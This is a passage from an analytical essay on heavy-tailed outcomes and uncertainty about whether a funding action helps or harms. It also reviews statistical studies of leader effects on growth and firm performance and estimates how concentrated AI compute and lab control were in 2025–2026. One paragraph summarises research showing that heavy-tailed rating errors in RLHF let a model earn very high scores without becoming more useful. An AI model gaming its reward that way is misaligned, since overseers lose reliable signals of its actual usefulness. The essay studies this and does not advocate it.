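About 99 percent of the projects turn out well in both versions, but the expected value is positive in one and negative in the other. The common cases, which are the ones people see, have almost no influence on the sign.

Learning from experience which version is true would take many projects. In the original version, the standard deviation of a single outcome is about 141, so the average of n projects has a standard error of 141/√n. The mean of 0.98 would be two standard errors above zero only after about 83,000 projects. If the standard deviation were 1, four or five projects would be enough.

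A funder might make 50 such grants in a career. The chance that none of them has an extreme result is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 percent. The funder would then have 50 small successes and no information about which extreme is more common. In another 27 percent of careers, disasters outnumber triumphs and the grants do harm in total, even though each was a good bet. Triumphs outnumber disasters in a further 27 percent, and would do so almost as often if the grants were bad bets. The funder therefore learns very little from 50 results about whether their judgement was sound.

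Taleb (2020) argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that most standard statistics rely on theorems designed for thin tails and need to be adapted or abandoned when extremes matter. But he also thinks that the less we understand the world, the easier it is to decide what to do, because survival comes first. Putting survival first is sound advice when only one option risks ruin, but it is less useful to people who disagree about whether making a grant or withholding it is more likely to contribute to a catastrophe.

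### Larger stakes do not reverse an effect

There is a simple objection to blaming sign uncertainty on extreme stakes: multiplying the payoffs, as with the $1 million grant, leaves the sign unchanged. Suppose that a nudge changes the probability of one huge good outcome, such as avoiding a catastrophe, by an amount d. If that outcome is worth S, the nudge is worth

d × S.

If d is one in a million, the nudge is worth 1 unit when S is a million and 1,000 units when S is a billion. If d is minus one in a million, the nudge does as much harm in each case.

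Higher stakes can even make a decision easier. If the nudge with the positive d takes 10 units to carry out, it is a waste when S is a million and clearly worthwhile when S is a billion. At the higher stakes, those 10 units hardly matter, so the decision depends only on the sign of d.

The objection also holds when there are several extreme outcomes. The value of the nudge is then

d₁S₁ + d₂S₂ + d₃S₃ + …,

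where S is positive for a good outcome and negative for a bad one. If a nudge makes every good outcome more likely and every bad one less likely, all the terms are positive, and so is their sum, however large the outcomes are. Heavy tails can therefore leave the sign in doubt in only two cases. Either the nudge leads to extreme outcomes by two opposed routes, or people don't know d well enough to say whether it is positive.

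It can be hard to tell whether an action helps or harms when it could either prevent a catastrophe or cause one. An asteroid impact could kill billions of people, but hardly anyone doubts that tracking asteroids is good. Deflecting them is more debatable, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it.

Actions in AI often affect risk in opposite directions. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI gave Open Philanthropy a board seat, which might have made the company more careful, but it also supplied money that might have made the company faster. If a grant like this lowers the chance of catastrophe by 3 in a million through greater care and raises it by 2 in a million through greater speed, the net effect is a reduction of 1 in a million. But if each of the two estimates could be wrong by half in either direction, the net effect could be anywhere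 from a reduction of 3.5 in a million to an increase of 1.5 in a million. People can therefore know each mechanism fairly well and still not know which has the larger effect.

In that example, both routes affect the chance of the same catastrophe, so its size doesn't affect the sign. Size matters when the routes lead to different extremes. The forum post *The three peaks of the long term future* argues that any attempt to improve the distant future could do enormous good or enormous harm. It might, for example, save a civilisation that goes on to spread factory farming through space. Suppose an action raises the chance of a wonderful future by 2 in 1,000 and the chance of a terrible one by 1 in 1,000. The action is good in expectation only if the terrible future is less than twice as bad as the wonderful one is good, so someone who knew both probabilities exactly could still be unsure of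 the sign.

The post's third peak is at zero, since events such as the rise of a global dictatorship can wipe out an action's effects. This reduces the expected benefit, and the post concludes that we should be less enthusiastic about such projects. But if such events are equally likely whether an action was helping or harming, they reduce the expected benefit and the expected harm by the same proportion, so the sign doesn't change.

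In the other case, d is poorly known. Insurers can estimate how much smoke alarms reduce deaths because there are many fires. A catastrophe that ends civilisation happens at most once, so nobody can measure how often a grant or a piece of advice prevents one. Estimates of d have to come from arguments about mechanisms, and a small absolute error may be larger than d itself.

The project with three outcomes is a case of this kind. Its chances of triumph and disaster are equal, so the extremes cancel out and leave a known benefit of about 1 unit. If the chance of disaster is actually a tenth of a percentage point higher, the mean falls by about 1 unit, enough to outweigh that benefit. Had the extremes been 100 instead of 1,000, the same error would have lowered the mean by only a tenth of a unit, to +0.88.

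### Limits on how good or bad an outcome can be

Real outcomes have limits, since a war, for example, cannot kill more people than are alive. Newman notes that forest fires may follow a power law only up to a certain size, beyond which they quickly become much rarer. With any upper limit, the mean and variance are both finite, so the problem of subtracting infinity from infinity does not arise.

But the mean may then depend on the limit. For a power law with an α of 1.8, Newman's figure for wars, and a smallest outcome of 1, the mean is 12 if the limit is 1,000, 59 if it is a million, and 248 if it is a billion. Suppose that four in five projects do good, one in five does harm, and the sizes of both effects follow this law. With a limit of 1,000 on each side, the average project does 7.2 units of good. If the limit on harm alone rises to a million, the average project does 2.3 units of harm.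 To know whether the average project helps or harms, a funder would have to know how bad the worst possible outcome is, even though it might never happen.

If the value of the future has upper and lower limits, an action can also have more room to do harm than good, or the reverse. Suppose the only possible outcomes are extinction, worth 0, and a flourishing future, worth 1. If the chance of flourishing is already 90 percent, an action can raise the expected value by at most 0.1 but could lower it by as much as 0.9. If the chance is 10 percent, those limits are reversed. They don't determine how likely a particular action is to help, but people who disagree about the danger from AI, as experts do, will also disagree about how much harm an action could still do.

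Some philosophers question whether we should maximise expected value when the payoffs are enormous. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) explores a different rule, stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if, for every level of value, it has at least as high a chance of reaching or exceeding that level, and for some level it has a higher chance. The paper examines when this rule favours a small chance of doing astronomical good, and finds that raising the payoff to 10⁵² makes little difference. Under such a rule, the size of the stakes would matter less to the decision, and the probabilities would matter more.

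### How much of the measured tail is error

The evidence that some projects do vastly more good than others is weaker than it looks. *Cost-effectiveness distributions, power laws and scale invariance* argues that some data on cost-effectiveness come close to a power law. But *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) showed that common ways of fitting power laws can give very inaccurate results and do not reveal whether the data follow a power law at all. For example, Newman generated a million numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. Fitting a straight line to a logarithmic plot, a common method, gave an exponent of 2.26. That error would raise the calculated mean from 3 to 4.8 times the smallest value.

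Clauset and colleagues reanalysed data that others had described as power laws and ruled some out. They found that wars, terrorism and the sizes of cities could plausibly follow power laws, but could equally well be log-normal (quoted in Daniel, 2019, *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'*). This matters for the expected sign because a log-normal distribution always has a finite mean and variance, although rare extremes may still dominate.

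Errors in estimates can also lengthen a tail. An estimate combines a project's true effect with error, so the projects that look best have usually been overestimated. An influential 2006 comparison of health programmes suggested that spending $1,000 on bednets saved 90 years of healthy life. According to 80,000 Hours, later estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell imply about 6 years. Some of the best opportunities had gone by then, but 80,000 Hours attributes most of the difference to errors in the original figure. Using researcher Greg Lewis's method, it calculated that if estimates had a correlation of only 0.5 with the truth, the apparent value of the best programmes could be 50 times too high.

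The same kind of error can create a false tail of harm. If every programme in a field did 1 unit of good and the measurements had a standard deviation of 2, about 31 percent of the programmes would appear harmful. Some of the 70 policies that appear harmful in Washington State's data may do so only because of measurement error. Error may also hide harm, since evaluation data can't include a rare disaster that hasn't happened yet.

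Even an accurate record of outcomes can mislead us about expected effects. As 80,000 Hours points out, if a thousand people buy lottery tickets and one of them wins, the results are extremely unequal even though every ticket had the same expected value. Likewise, a list of AI projects might include one triumph and one disaster that nobody could have told apart beforehand. The projects' realised effects would then be heavy-tailed even though their expected effects were not.

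*Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* (Weiler, 2024) argues that because many people contribute to most outcomes, it is unclear how much of the good or harm belongs to any one of them. Two weeks later, after reading comments, Weiler softened some of the conclusions but still endorsed most of the essay. The problem of dividing up credit is less serious for someone choosing between two actions, who only needs to compare what would happen after each.

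None of this rules out heavy tails in AI, where nobody has a set of measured effects to check, but it does mean that a funder should distrust very high estimates. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies a similar problem in RLHF, where a second model often stands in for the human raters. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model's behaviour. The paper proves that if the errors in the ratings have a heavy enough tail, a model can get very high scores under this penalty without becoming more useful. The open-source rating models it tested seemed to have light tails, so this may not be happening yet. A funder who ranks projects by estimated impact takes a similar risk, since a project may rank first only because its estimate leaves out a rare disaster.

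## Statistical studies of whether individual leaders matter

The few-actors claim needs evidence of a *leader effect*, the part of an outcome that would have differed under another leader. Nobody has measured this for the heads of AI labs, but economists and political scientists have tried to measure it for presidents, mayors, company executives and sports coaches.

A leader's record does not show whether the leader made a difference. Berry and Fowler (2021) note in *Leadership or luck?* that the American economy grew by more than 6 percent a year in Harry Truman's second term, faster than under any other post-war president. It might have grown as fast under someone else. Growth also depends on wars, commodity prices and luck, and good years tend to come in runs, so a leader may take office at the start of a boom that would have happened anyway. Bad years can also cause a change of leader.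 A government that falls in a recession has a poor record even if it did nothing to cause the recession.

### Deaths in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, looked for changes of leader whose timing had nothing to do with the economy. Among 1,108 national leaders who held power between 1945 and 2000, they found 77 who had died in office of natural causes or in accidents, and they had usable growth data for 57 of these. They left out assassinations because economic trouble might provoke them. The leaders who died included Mao Zedong, who had Parkinson's disease; Samora Machel of Mozambique, who died in a plane crash; and the Australian prime minister Harold Holt, who drowned while skin-diving.

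These deaths serve as a natural experiment because chance determines when the leader changes. Past growth did not predict when a leader would die. When Jones and Olken pretended that each death had happened five or six years earlier, they found no unusual change in growth.

They compared average growth in the five years before each death with average growth in the five years after it. If leaders made no difference, these changes would be no larger than the ones that luck produces at other times. In fact their variance was 31 percent larger. Annual growth in these countries has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so luck alone gives the difference between two five-year averages a variance of

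2 × 6² ÷ 5 = 14.4.

An extra 31 percent is about 4.5. Two leaders contribute to each change, the one who died and the successor, so each accounts for half of this, or 2.25. The square root of 2.25 is 1.5, so a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth every year. This assumes that a successor is no more like the dead leader than any other politician is. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, the true effect is larger.

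In a single year, a leader's effect of 1.5 points is small next to luck, which has a standard deviation of 6 points. But the leader's effect repeats each year, while good and bad luck partly cancel out. Over ten years, the leader's effect adds up to 15 points, and the standard deviation of luck grows only to about 19.

Growth changed by an average of −0.1 percentage points after a leader's death, which is close to zero. Neither the leader's age nor the number of years in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall. Someone who knew that a leader was about to die would have had reason to expect an unusually large change in growth, but could not have predicted its direction. This is consistent with what the few-actors claim predicts about whether the actual effect turns out positive or negative.

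The effect depended on the political system. A one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised annual growth by 2.1 percentage points among 29 autocrats, but Jones and Olken detected no effect among 22 democratic leaders. The clearest results came from nine autocrats who ruled without political parties. Inflation also changed after autocrats died, but wars neither started nor stopped more often than usual.

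The evidence for the overall effect is not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, changes this large would still occur about 6 percent of the time by one statistical test and 2 percent by the other. Twenty-two deaths are too few to rule out a moderate effect in democracies.

A later study, *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009), examines assassinations. A country where someone tries to kill the leader may already be in turmoil, so Jones and Olken compared successful attempts with failed ones. The outcome of an attempt may depend on chance, such as the path of a bullet. The study covered 298 attempts between 1875 and 2004, 59 of them successful, according to *Kill Joy*, a summary in Reason magazine. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after the assassination of an autocrat than after a failed attempt. Jones and Olken conclude that small sources of randomness can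 have a pronounced effect on history.

Unlike the result on growth, this one has a direction, because removing an autocrat made democracy more likely on average. So even when an outcome depends on one person's fate, the average direction of the effect can be predictable. If killing an autocrat never prevents a move to democracy, it changed the outcome in only about one case in eight.

### Shuffling the leaders

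Deaths in office are rare, and a sudden death may itself disrupt an economy. Berry and Fowler devised a test that uses every leader, whatever ended the leader's term. It has four steps:

1. Work out average growth under each leader, and calculate how much of the variation in growth these averages account for. This share is called r².
2. Shuffle the order of the leaders within each country, keeping the length of each term the same.
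3. Calculate r² again for the shuffled history.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times, and count how often a shuffled history gives a higher r² than the real one.

For example, a country might grow by 5, 5 and 2 percent in three successive years, with one leader serving for the first two years and another for the third. The leaders' averages match the yearly figures exactly, so r² is 1. If the one-year leader had served first, the other would have had one year of 5 percent growth and one of 2 percent, and r² would be 0.25. Luck could easily produce this pattern in one country. But if real terms of office fit changes in growth better than shuffled ones do across 150 countries, leaders probably affect growth.

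The shuffling matters because r² can be high even when leaders have no effect. American mayors appeared to explain 61 percent of the variation in employment under their real terms, and the figure was the same after Berry and Fowler shuffled the terms.

For national leaders, the real r² was 0.275 and the average shuffled one was 0.244. Only 3 of 1,000 shuffled histories had a higher r² than the real one. Berry and Fowler estimate that leaders account for about 24 percent of the variation in growth, and that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 points a year. Jones and Olken got almost exactly the same figure with a different method. Berry and Fowler get 1.5 by multiplying the 24 percent by growth's standard deviation of 6 points, so the 24 percent is a share of the standard deviation. As a share of the variance, the usual measure, it would be about 6 percent.

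They also found effects of about 2 points in countries that were always autocracies and 1.5 points in countries that changed system, but none in countries that were always democracies. The table shows how many outcomes had an effect large enough that chance would produce it less than 5 percent of the time.

| Leaders | Outcomes tested | Outcomes with a detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| National leaders | 1 | 1 (economic growth) |
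| American state governors | 7 | 3 (state revenue, federal aid, property crime) |
| Mayors of large American cities | 6 | 0 |
| Chief executives of large American companies | 9 | 1 (cash holdings) |
| Coaches in six American sports competitions | 24 | 22 |

Even the one result for chief executives may be luck, since nine independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 37 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. Earlier studies reported large effects for chief executives, but Berry and Fowler argue that those studies did not account for runs of good and bad years.

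A null result is possible even if few people could do the job. If companies choose their chief executives carefully, the people who reach the top may be about equally good, and replacing one with another would change little. Berry and Fowler suggest the same explanation for democracies. This explanation fits people who rose through a demanding selection process better than it fits founders, who hold their posts because they started the company.

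The results for governors may be the most relevant to AI. Different governors raised different amounts of money, even within the same party, but incomes and employment in their states did not detectably differ as a result. The head of an AI lab could similarly have a large effect on the lab's policies but a much smaller effect on the overall danger from AI, which also depends on rivals, governments and the technology.

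The test often misses small effects. Berry and Fowler also assumed that leaders influence outcomes only while they are in office, so consequences that appear ten years after a decision would count towards a later leader's record. Many decisions about AI safety could have delayed consequences like these.

### Leaders matter, but nobody can say which

The studies described so far test whether leaders differ at all, while *Leader Value Added* (2020) tries to identify which ones were good for growth. It covers 646 leaders since 1950 who had served at least three years. For 602 of them, Easterly and Pennings could not tell whether the leader had helped or harmed growth.

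They borrowed their method from research on how much individual schoolteachers raise test scores. It shrinks each leader's record towards the average, and shrinks it more when luck could explain more of it. Take a leader who governs for four years while the economy grows 4 points a year faster than usual. In Easterly and Pennings' simulations, leaders' true effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a year's luck has one of 5. Averaged over four years, luck has a variance of 5² ÷ 4 = 6.25, compared with 1.5² = 2.25 for leaders. The share of the record that the leader deserves credit for is therefore

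2.25 ÷ (2.25 + 6.25) = 0.26.

The best estimate of the leader's effect is 0.26 × 4, or about +1.1 points, but the 95 percent range runs from −1.5 to +3.6, so this leader may well have done harm. With these figures, a leader who really was one standard deviation better than average, and who had average luck, would have to govern for about 52 years before the range excluded zero. This calculation also ignores the difficulty of working out how fast the country would usually grow.

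The same numbers show how leaders can matter in general even when nobody can say which of them were good. If a thousand leaders each served four years, luck alone would give their records a variance of 6.25, and real differences between leaders would raise it to 8.5, or 36 percent more. Chance rarely shifts the variance of a group that large by more than about 9 percent, so the increase would be unmistakable. But nobody could tell from the data which of the impressive records came from ability and which from luck. Jones and Olken had only 57 deaths to study, and chance can easily shift the variance of a group that small by 20 percent or more, which is why their result was close to the borderline.

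Judging leaders by average growth in office is less accurate than assuming they are all equally good. In the simulations, estimates of a leader's true effect had a root-mean-square error of 3.2 points using average growth, 1.5 assuming equal leaders, and 1.3 using the best method. Under the best method, Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, ranks 186th, because China's growth was erratic and most other Chinese leaders also had fast growth. Four Japanese prime ministers of the 1950s and 1960s are among the 26 leaders with a clearly positive effect. Dwight Eisenhower is among the 18 with a clearly negative one, partly because Europe was growing so quickly at the time.

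Easterly and Pennings also question the idea that autocrats are special. Leaders of democracies make up 27 percent of their sample but 36 percent of the leaders with a clear effect. Leader quality varied somewhat more in autocracies, with a standard deviation of 1.35 points compared with 1.04 in established democracies, but the gap could easily be due to chance. Growth in autocracies was also about twice as erratic for reasons other than leader quality, which makes a good or bad autocrat harder to spot.

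Easterly and Pennings's estimate for democracies conflicts with the two studies that found no effect there. They infer the effect from how similar growth is in different years under the same leader. Those years are also close together in time, so a long boom can look like the effect of a good leader. Shuffling corrects for this, which is a reason to give more weight to Berry and Fowler's null result. The counts above come from the 2020 version of Easterly and Pennings's paper. The version published in 2025, *Leader value added*, uses a different method to calculate the uncertainty.

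Sports coaches have far clearer goals than presidents, but it still takes years to tell whether a coach is good. Berry and Fowler simulated American football leagues in which every coach was equally good. In 62 percent of them, at least one coach had a first season as good as the best first season on record. They needed at least five seasons of results to confidently call any real coach better than average. They could say this of Bill Belichick after 17 seasons, because luck produced a record like his in only 5 of 10,000 simulated leagues.

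Judging whether a particular lab head makes AI safer is much harder, because there is no yearly score for AI safety.

### Powerful chief executives

Berry and Fowler asked whether companies do better under some chief executives than others. A different question is whether results vary more when one person makes the decisions, as Sah and Stiglitz's theory implies. Adams and colleagues tested this on 336 large American firms between 1992 and 1999. They counted a chief executive as more powerful if he or she

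- had founded the firm,
- was the only one of its managers on the board, or
- held the main titles alone, as chairman and president or as chairman of a firm with no president or chief operating officer.

Founders made the clearest difference. In a typical month, the share prices of founder-run firms strayed 18.5 percent further than other firms' did from what would be expected from the stock market's movements. Over the whole period, their returns were about 22 percent more volatile. These figures allow for the firm's age, size, debt and industry, since young technology firms are volatile whoever runs them. Being the only manager on the board added 4.6 percent to the monthly figure, and holding several titles had no clear effect.

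Firms with powerful chief executives did not do worse on average. Firms run by founders had a return on assets about 1.7 percentage points higher, and powerful chief executives ran both the best and the worst performers. But the sample includes only firms that were among America's 500 largest in 1998. It excludes founders who had ruined their companies before then, so the average probably overstates how well founder-run firms perform.

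Volatility might also increase a chief executive's power, for example if a firm in crisis puts one person in charge. Adams and colleagues found that extreme results did not predict a later increase in that power. They also used the deaths of founders before 1992 and the number of founders each firm had to isolate differences in who was in charge that were unrelated to recent performance. With this method, the estimated effect of having a founder in charge was about four times as large. This supports their view that power causes volatility, but an effect of that size would nearly double a typical firm's volatility, which is hard to believe.

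These findings are compatible with Berry and Fowler's null result. An executive who makes a very good decision one year and a very bad one the next will have an average record, but the company's performance will be volatile. If powerful executives are like this, a founder's past successes are little help in predicting whether the next decision will be good.

The effect also depended on the industry. Adams and colleagues used experts' ratings of how much freedom managers have in different industries, given such things as regulation, competition and the need for heavy investment. All three kinds of power made share prices vary more in industries where managers had a lot of freedom, but a powerful chief executive made virtually no difference where managers had little.

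More recent evidence suggests the opposite. Gong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CEO Power and Dispersion of Acquirer Returns*, studied 3,180 takeovers that American companies announced between 1996 and 2023, and measured how the buyer's share price reacted. When the chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful, favourable reactions were 5.7 percent smaller on average and unfavourable ones 5.1 percent smaller. Powerful executives seemed to avoid risky deals, especially during the financial crisis. Gong and colleagues suggest that a failed takeover is so visible that an executive can lose his job or reputation over it.

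The two studies may disagree partly because they measure different kinds of power. Gong and colleagues gave a chief executive one point each for also being chairman, having a large board, having a board with few independent members, serving for a long time, and having strong defences against a hostile takeover. They gave no points for being a founder, which mattered most in the earlier study. Their result is also less robust than it may appear, since the raw data show no clear relationship between power and the spread of returns until they adjust for the year, the industry and the features of each firm and deal.

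Both studies draw on Sah and Stiglitz, which is possible because a chief executive's power can mean two things. Requiring the chief executive's approval for every deal, in addition to the board's, adds a hurdle, so fewer risky deals get through, whereas letting the chief executive push a deal past a reluctant board removes one. Similarly, whether a powerful lab head makes AI development more or less erratic may depend on whether they mostly use their power to stop things or to start them.

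### Labs run by their founders

Founders still run several frontier labs, so the finding about founders seems the most likely to apply to AI. Managers in the industry also have freedom in some respects, since regulation is light and nobody knows which products will succeed. But chief executives have less room to choose because training the most capable models takes enormous investment and the labs compete hard.

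Even if the measured effect applied in full, it would add little to the uncertainty about whether an action helps or harms. An action with a foreseeable benefit of 1 unit does harm 31 percent of the time when everything else that affects the result has a standard deviation of 2 units. Increasing that standard deviation by 22 percent raises the chance of harm to 34 percent.

The effect on a founder's decisions could be much larger than the effect on share prices, which mostly reflect things that no chief executive controls. If an ordinary executive's decisions account for a tenth of the variance in a firm's returns, the variance due to a founder's decisions would have to be nearly six times as large to make the firm's returns 22 percent more volatile. Founders may be that erratic, or founder-run firms may be volatile for some other reason that Adams and colleagues could not adjust for.

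Share prices also cannot reflect the full harm of a catastrophe, because shareholders can lose no more than their investment, whereas a lab's mistakes could harm people who have no stake in it. None of the studies measures how often a powerful leader causes a disaster on that scale, so they provide little evidence for or against the claim about extreme stakes.

A founder with a compliant board, like an autocrat, faces few formal constraints. But an autocrat also controls a country's police, courts and currency, while a lab's unhappy employees and customers can leave for a competitor. The studies of national leaders support only the modest conclusion that it matters more who is in charge where other people cannot overrule them. To predict the effect of a nudge on a lab, it would therefore help to know what its board, its investors and the law can actually prevent.

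These studies also all compare one leader with another, while most nudges leave the same person in charge. If replacing a leader would change little, so would persuading the current leader to act as the successor would. But a large leader effect does not show that leaders listen to advice, and none of these studies measures how they respond to it.

Nobody can yet run the same tests on AI labs. Jones and Olken needed dozens of leaders' deaths. Berry and Fowler's method shuffles the leaders within each organisation, so it requires organisations that have had at least two leaders with terms of different lengths, which excludes any lab that only its founder has run.

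## Measurements of how concentrated AI decision-making is

The number of frontier labs is easier to measure than how much their leaders matter. The best figures are for computing power, or compute, which companies need to train models and run them for customers. Epoch AI, a research group, uses company disclosures, analysts' reports and its own study of data centres to estimate who holds it. To compare different chips, it converts them into equivalents of the H100, a common Nvidia chip, based on how many operations each can perform per second. Epoch AI cautions that the conversion is approximate, because chips also differ in memory and software.

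### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about 25 percent of this compute, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI found that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

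Meta had the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s, or 11.5 percent. If Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle split the remaining 34.5 percent equally, each of them also had 11.5 percent, and the concentration index (the sum of the squared shares) was

0.25² + 4 × 0.115² = 0.0625 + 0.0529 = 0.115.

The effective number of owners, which is 1 divided by the index, was then 8.7. If Microsoft instead had as much compute as Google, and Oracle had almost none, the index would be 0.147 and the effective number would be 6.8. The other 29 percent of the world's compute hardly affects these figures as long as no single owner has much of it.

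But the companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train models on them. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much each of the five largest frontier labs was using in December 2025:

| Lab | Compute used (H100s) | Share of the five | Share squared |
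|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 0.010 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 0.222 |

An index of 0.222 gives an effective number of 4.5, close to the 5 that five equal labs would give. Some of the estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million. Even with Google DeepMind at the top of its range and the other four labs at the bottom of theirs, the effective number would still be 3.6.

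These calculations cover only the five labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 16 million H100s in operation at the time, so the five labs used about 38 percent of the total. The rest went to uses such as recommending videos, serving less advanced models and biology research. For the whole world, the effective number was about 31 (an index of 0.033) if thousands of small users shared the remaining compute, or 14 if ten users shared it equally.

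The five labs' share may grow quickly. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute, grow a third faster than everyone else, and have about 80 percent within five years. If they split that evenly, the effective number for the whole world would fall to about 3. Figures from the end of 2025 are going out of date. Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of what the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

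Compute is also an imperfect guide to who builds the best models. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that Google DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at writing software with AI agents, although Google as a whole owned more compute than any other company. Meta was spending heavily to catch up. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch AI's database of notable models to show that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

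### Who supplies the chips

Concentration increases further up the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the chips that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle use, while Google relies mainly on its own. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the leading designs. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to print them, so the concentration index for those machines is 1.

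China has more suppliers of AI chips than it used to. The market research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia had 55 percent of Chinese sales, Huawei nearly 20 percent, Alibaba's T-Head about 6 percent and AMD 4 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. These shares give an index of about 0.35 and an effective number of suppliers just under 3. But IDC counted chips, and some chips are much more powerful than others. Epoch AI measured computing power instead and found that Huawei had recently overtaken Nvidia as China's main source.

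A supplier with a monopoly does not necessarily decide much. ASML could hold up the whole industry, but it normally sells to any customer who can pay and whom it can legally supply. Nvidia depends on a few large customers. Epoch AI notes that four or five provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Governments have intervened more directly, and an official who can make or reverse a decision on export controls may own no chips. Nvidia stopped official exports of one chip to China after the United States tightened its controls, and by April 2026 it was preparing to export a more advanced one.

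### Who controls each lab

Legal control inside the labs is more concentrated than the shares suggest. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg had about 61 percent of the votes at Meta, although he owned about 13 percent of the company, because his shares carry extra votes. If thousands of small shareholders had the other 39 percent, the index would be 0.61², or 0.37, and the effective number would be 2.7. But the effective number of decision-makers is one, because Zuckerberg wins every ordinary vote.

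Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together had just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, although neither runs it. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, so the head of DeepMind answers to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and ultimately to the two founders if they agree. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which has absorbed his AI company xAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to give some control to people who are not there to make money. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owned about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent. Unlike Microsoft, the foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. This is a weaker check than it seems, because the foundation and the company had almost the same directors. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in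 Anthropic, and the plan was for them to eventually have the power to elect a majority of its board. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

These rules determine who could win a dispute, but not how often anybody starts one.

### Seven signatures

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six as Musk, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Their companies include the five labs with the most compute and the leading designer of AI chips.

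The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to prevent them from hacking into other systems. Each company would also hire an independent auditor and set up a board committee to review the results. The commitments are voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced any means of enforcement, and that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord leaves open whether these steps could later become law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered it in many ways a positive step, but one that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

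In October a White House task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it also commissioned a study of risks in cybersecurity, biology and the control of models. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December the companies are to form internal safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls, and by 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to hold the board reviews by 31 January too. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and the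 auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord shows that a small group of people is in charge of most frontier development. It is weaker evidence that they can change its course because, as Rugaber and colleagues note, the companies were already doing some of what they promised or had previously committed to it. An agreement that required each company to give up something valuable would test this better. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the four largest owners of AI compute, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

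Mostly the same companies have since signed other documents. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French lab Mistral signed the Paris Call, which commits them to having ways to shut models down. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thought it lacked means of enforcement. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) describes ten principles that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft accepted in December after a meeting with King Charles. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore made three sets of promises in about ten weeks. Governments, in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), said that no single state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks.

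### What the leaders say about concentration

Some of the people who hold this power say it worries them. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive warned in August against a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI and everyone else loses their say. Altman also thought fear of AI escaping human control could bring this about by persuading people to trade liberty for safety.

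Wheatley took this as a reference to Amodei, who has called for governments to have more power over dangerous AI. Altman and Amodei both have a stake in the argument. Stricter regulation would move some decisions to the government from Altman's company, OpenAI, which keeps its most powerful models closed. Amodei's position could help Anthropic, since a leading lab can usually afford to follow expensive rules more easily than a new competitor can. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want American companies to release more *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, modify and run. This would spread control more widely and give Nvidia more customers.

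Altman's warning is therefore poor evidence about which remedy would work. It is slightly better evidence that control is concentrated, because he heads the lab that was probably using the most compute and so has little to gain from drawing attention to the concentration.

### Who else has a say

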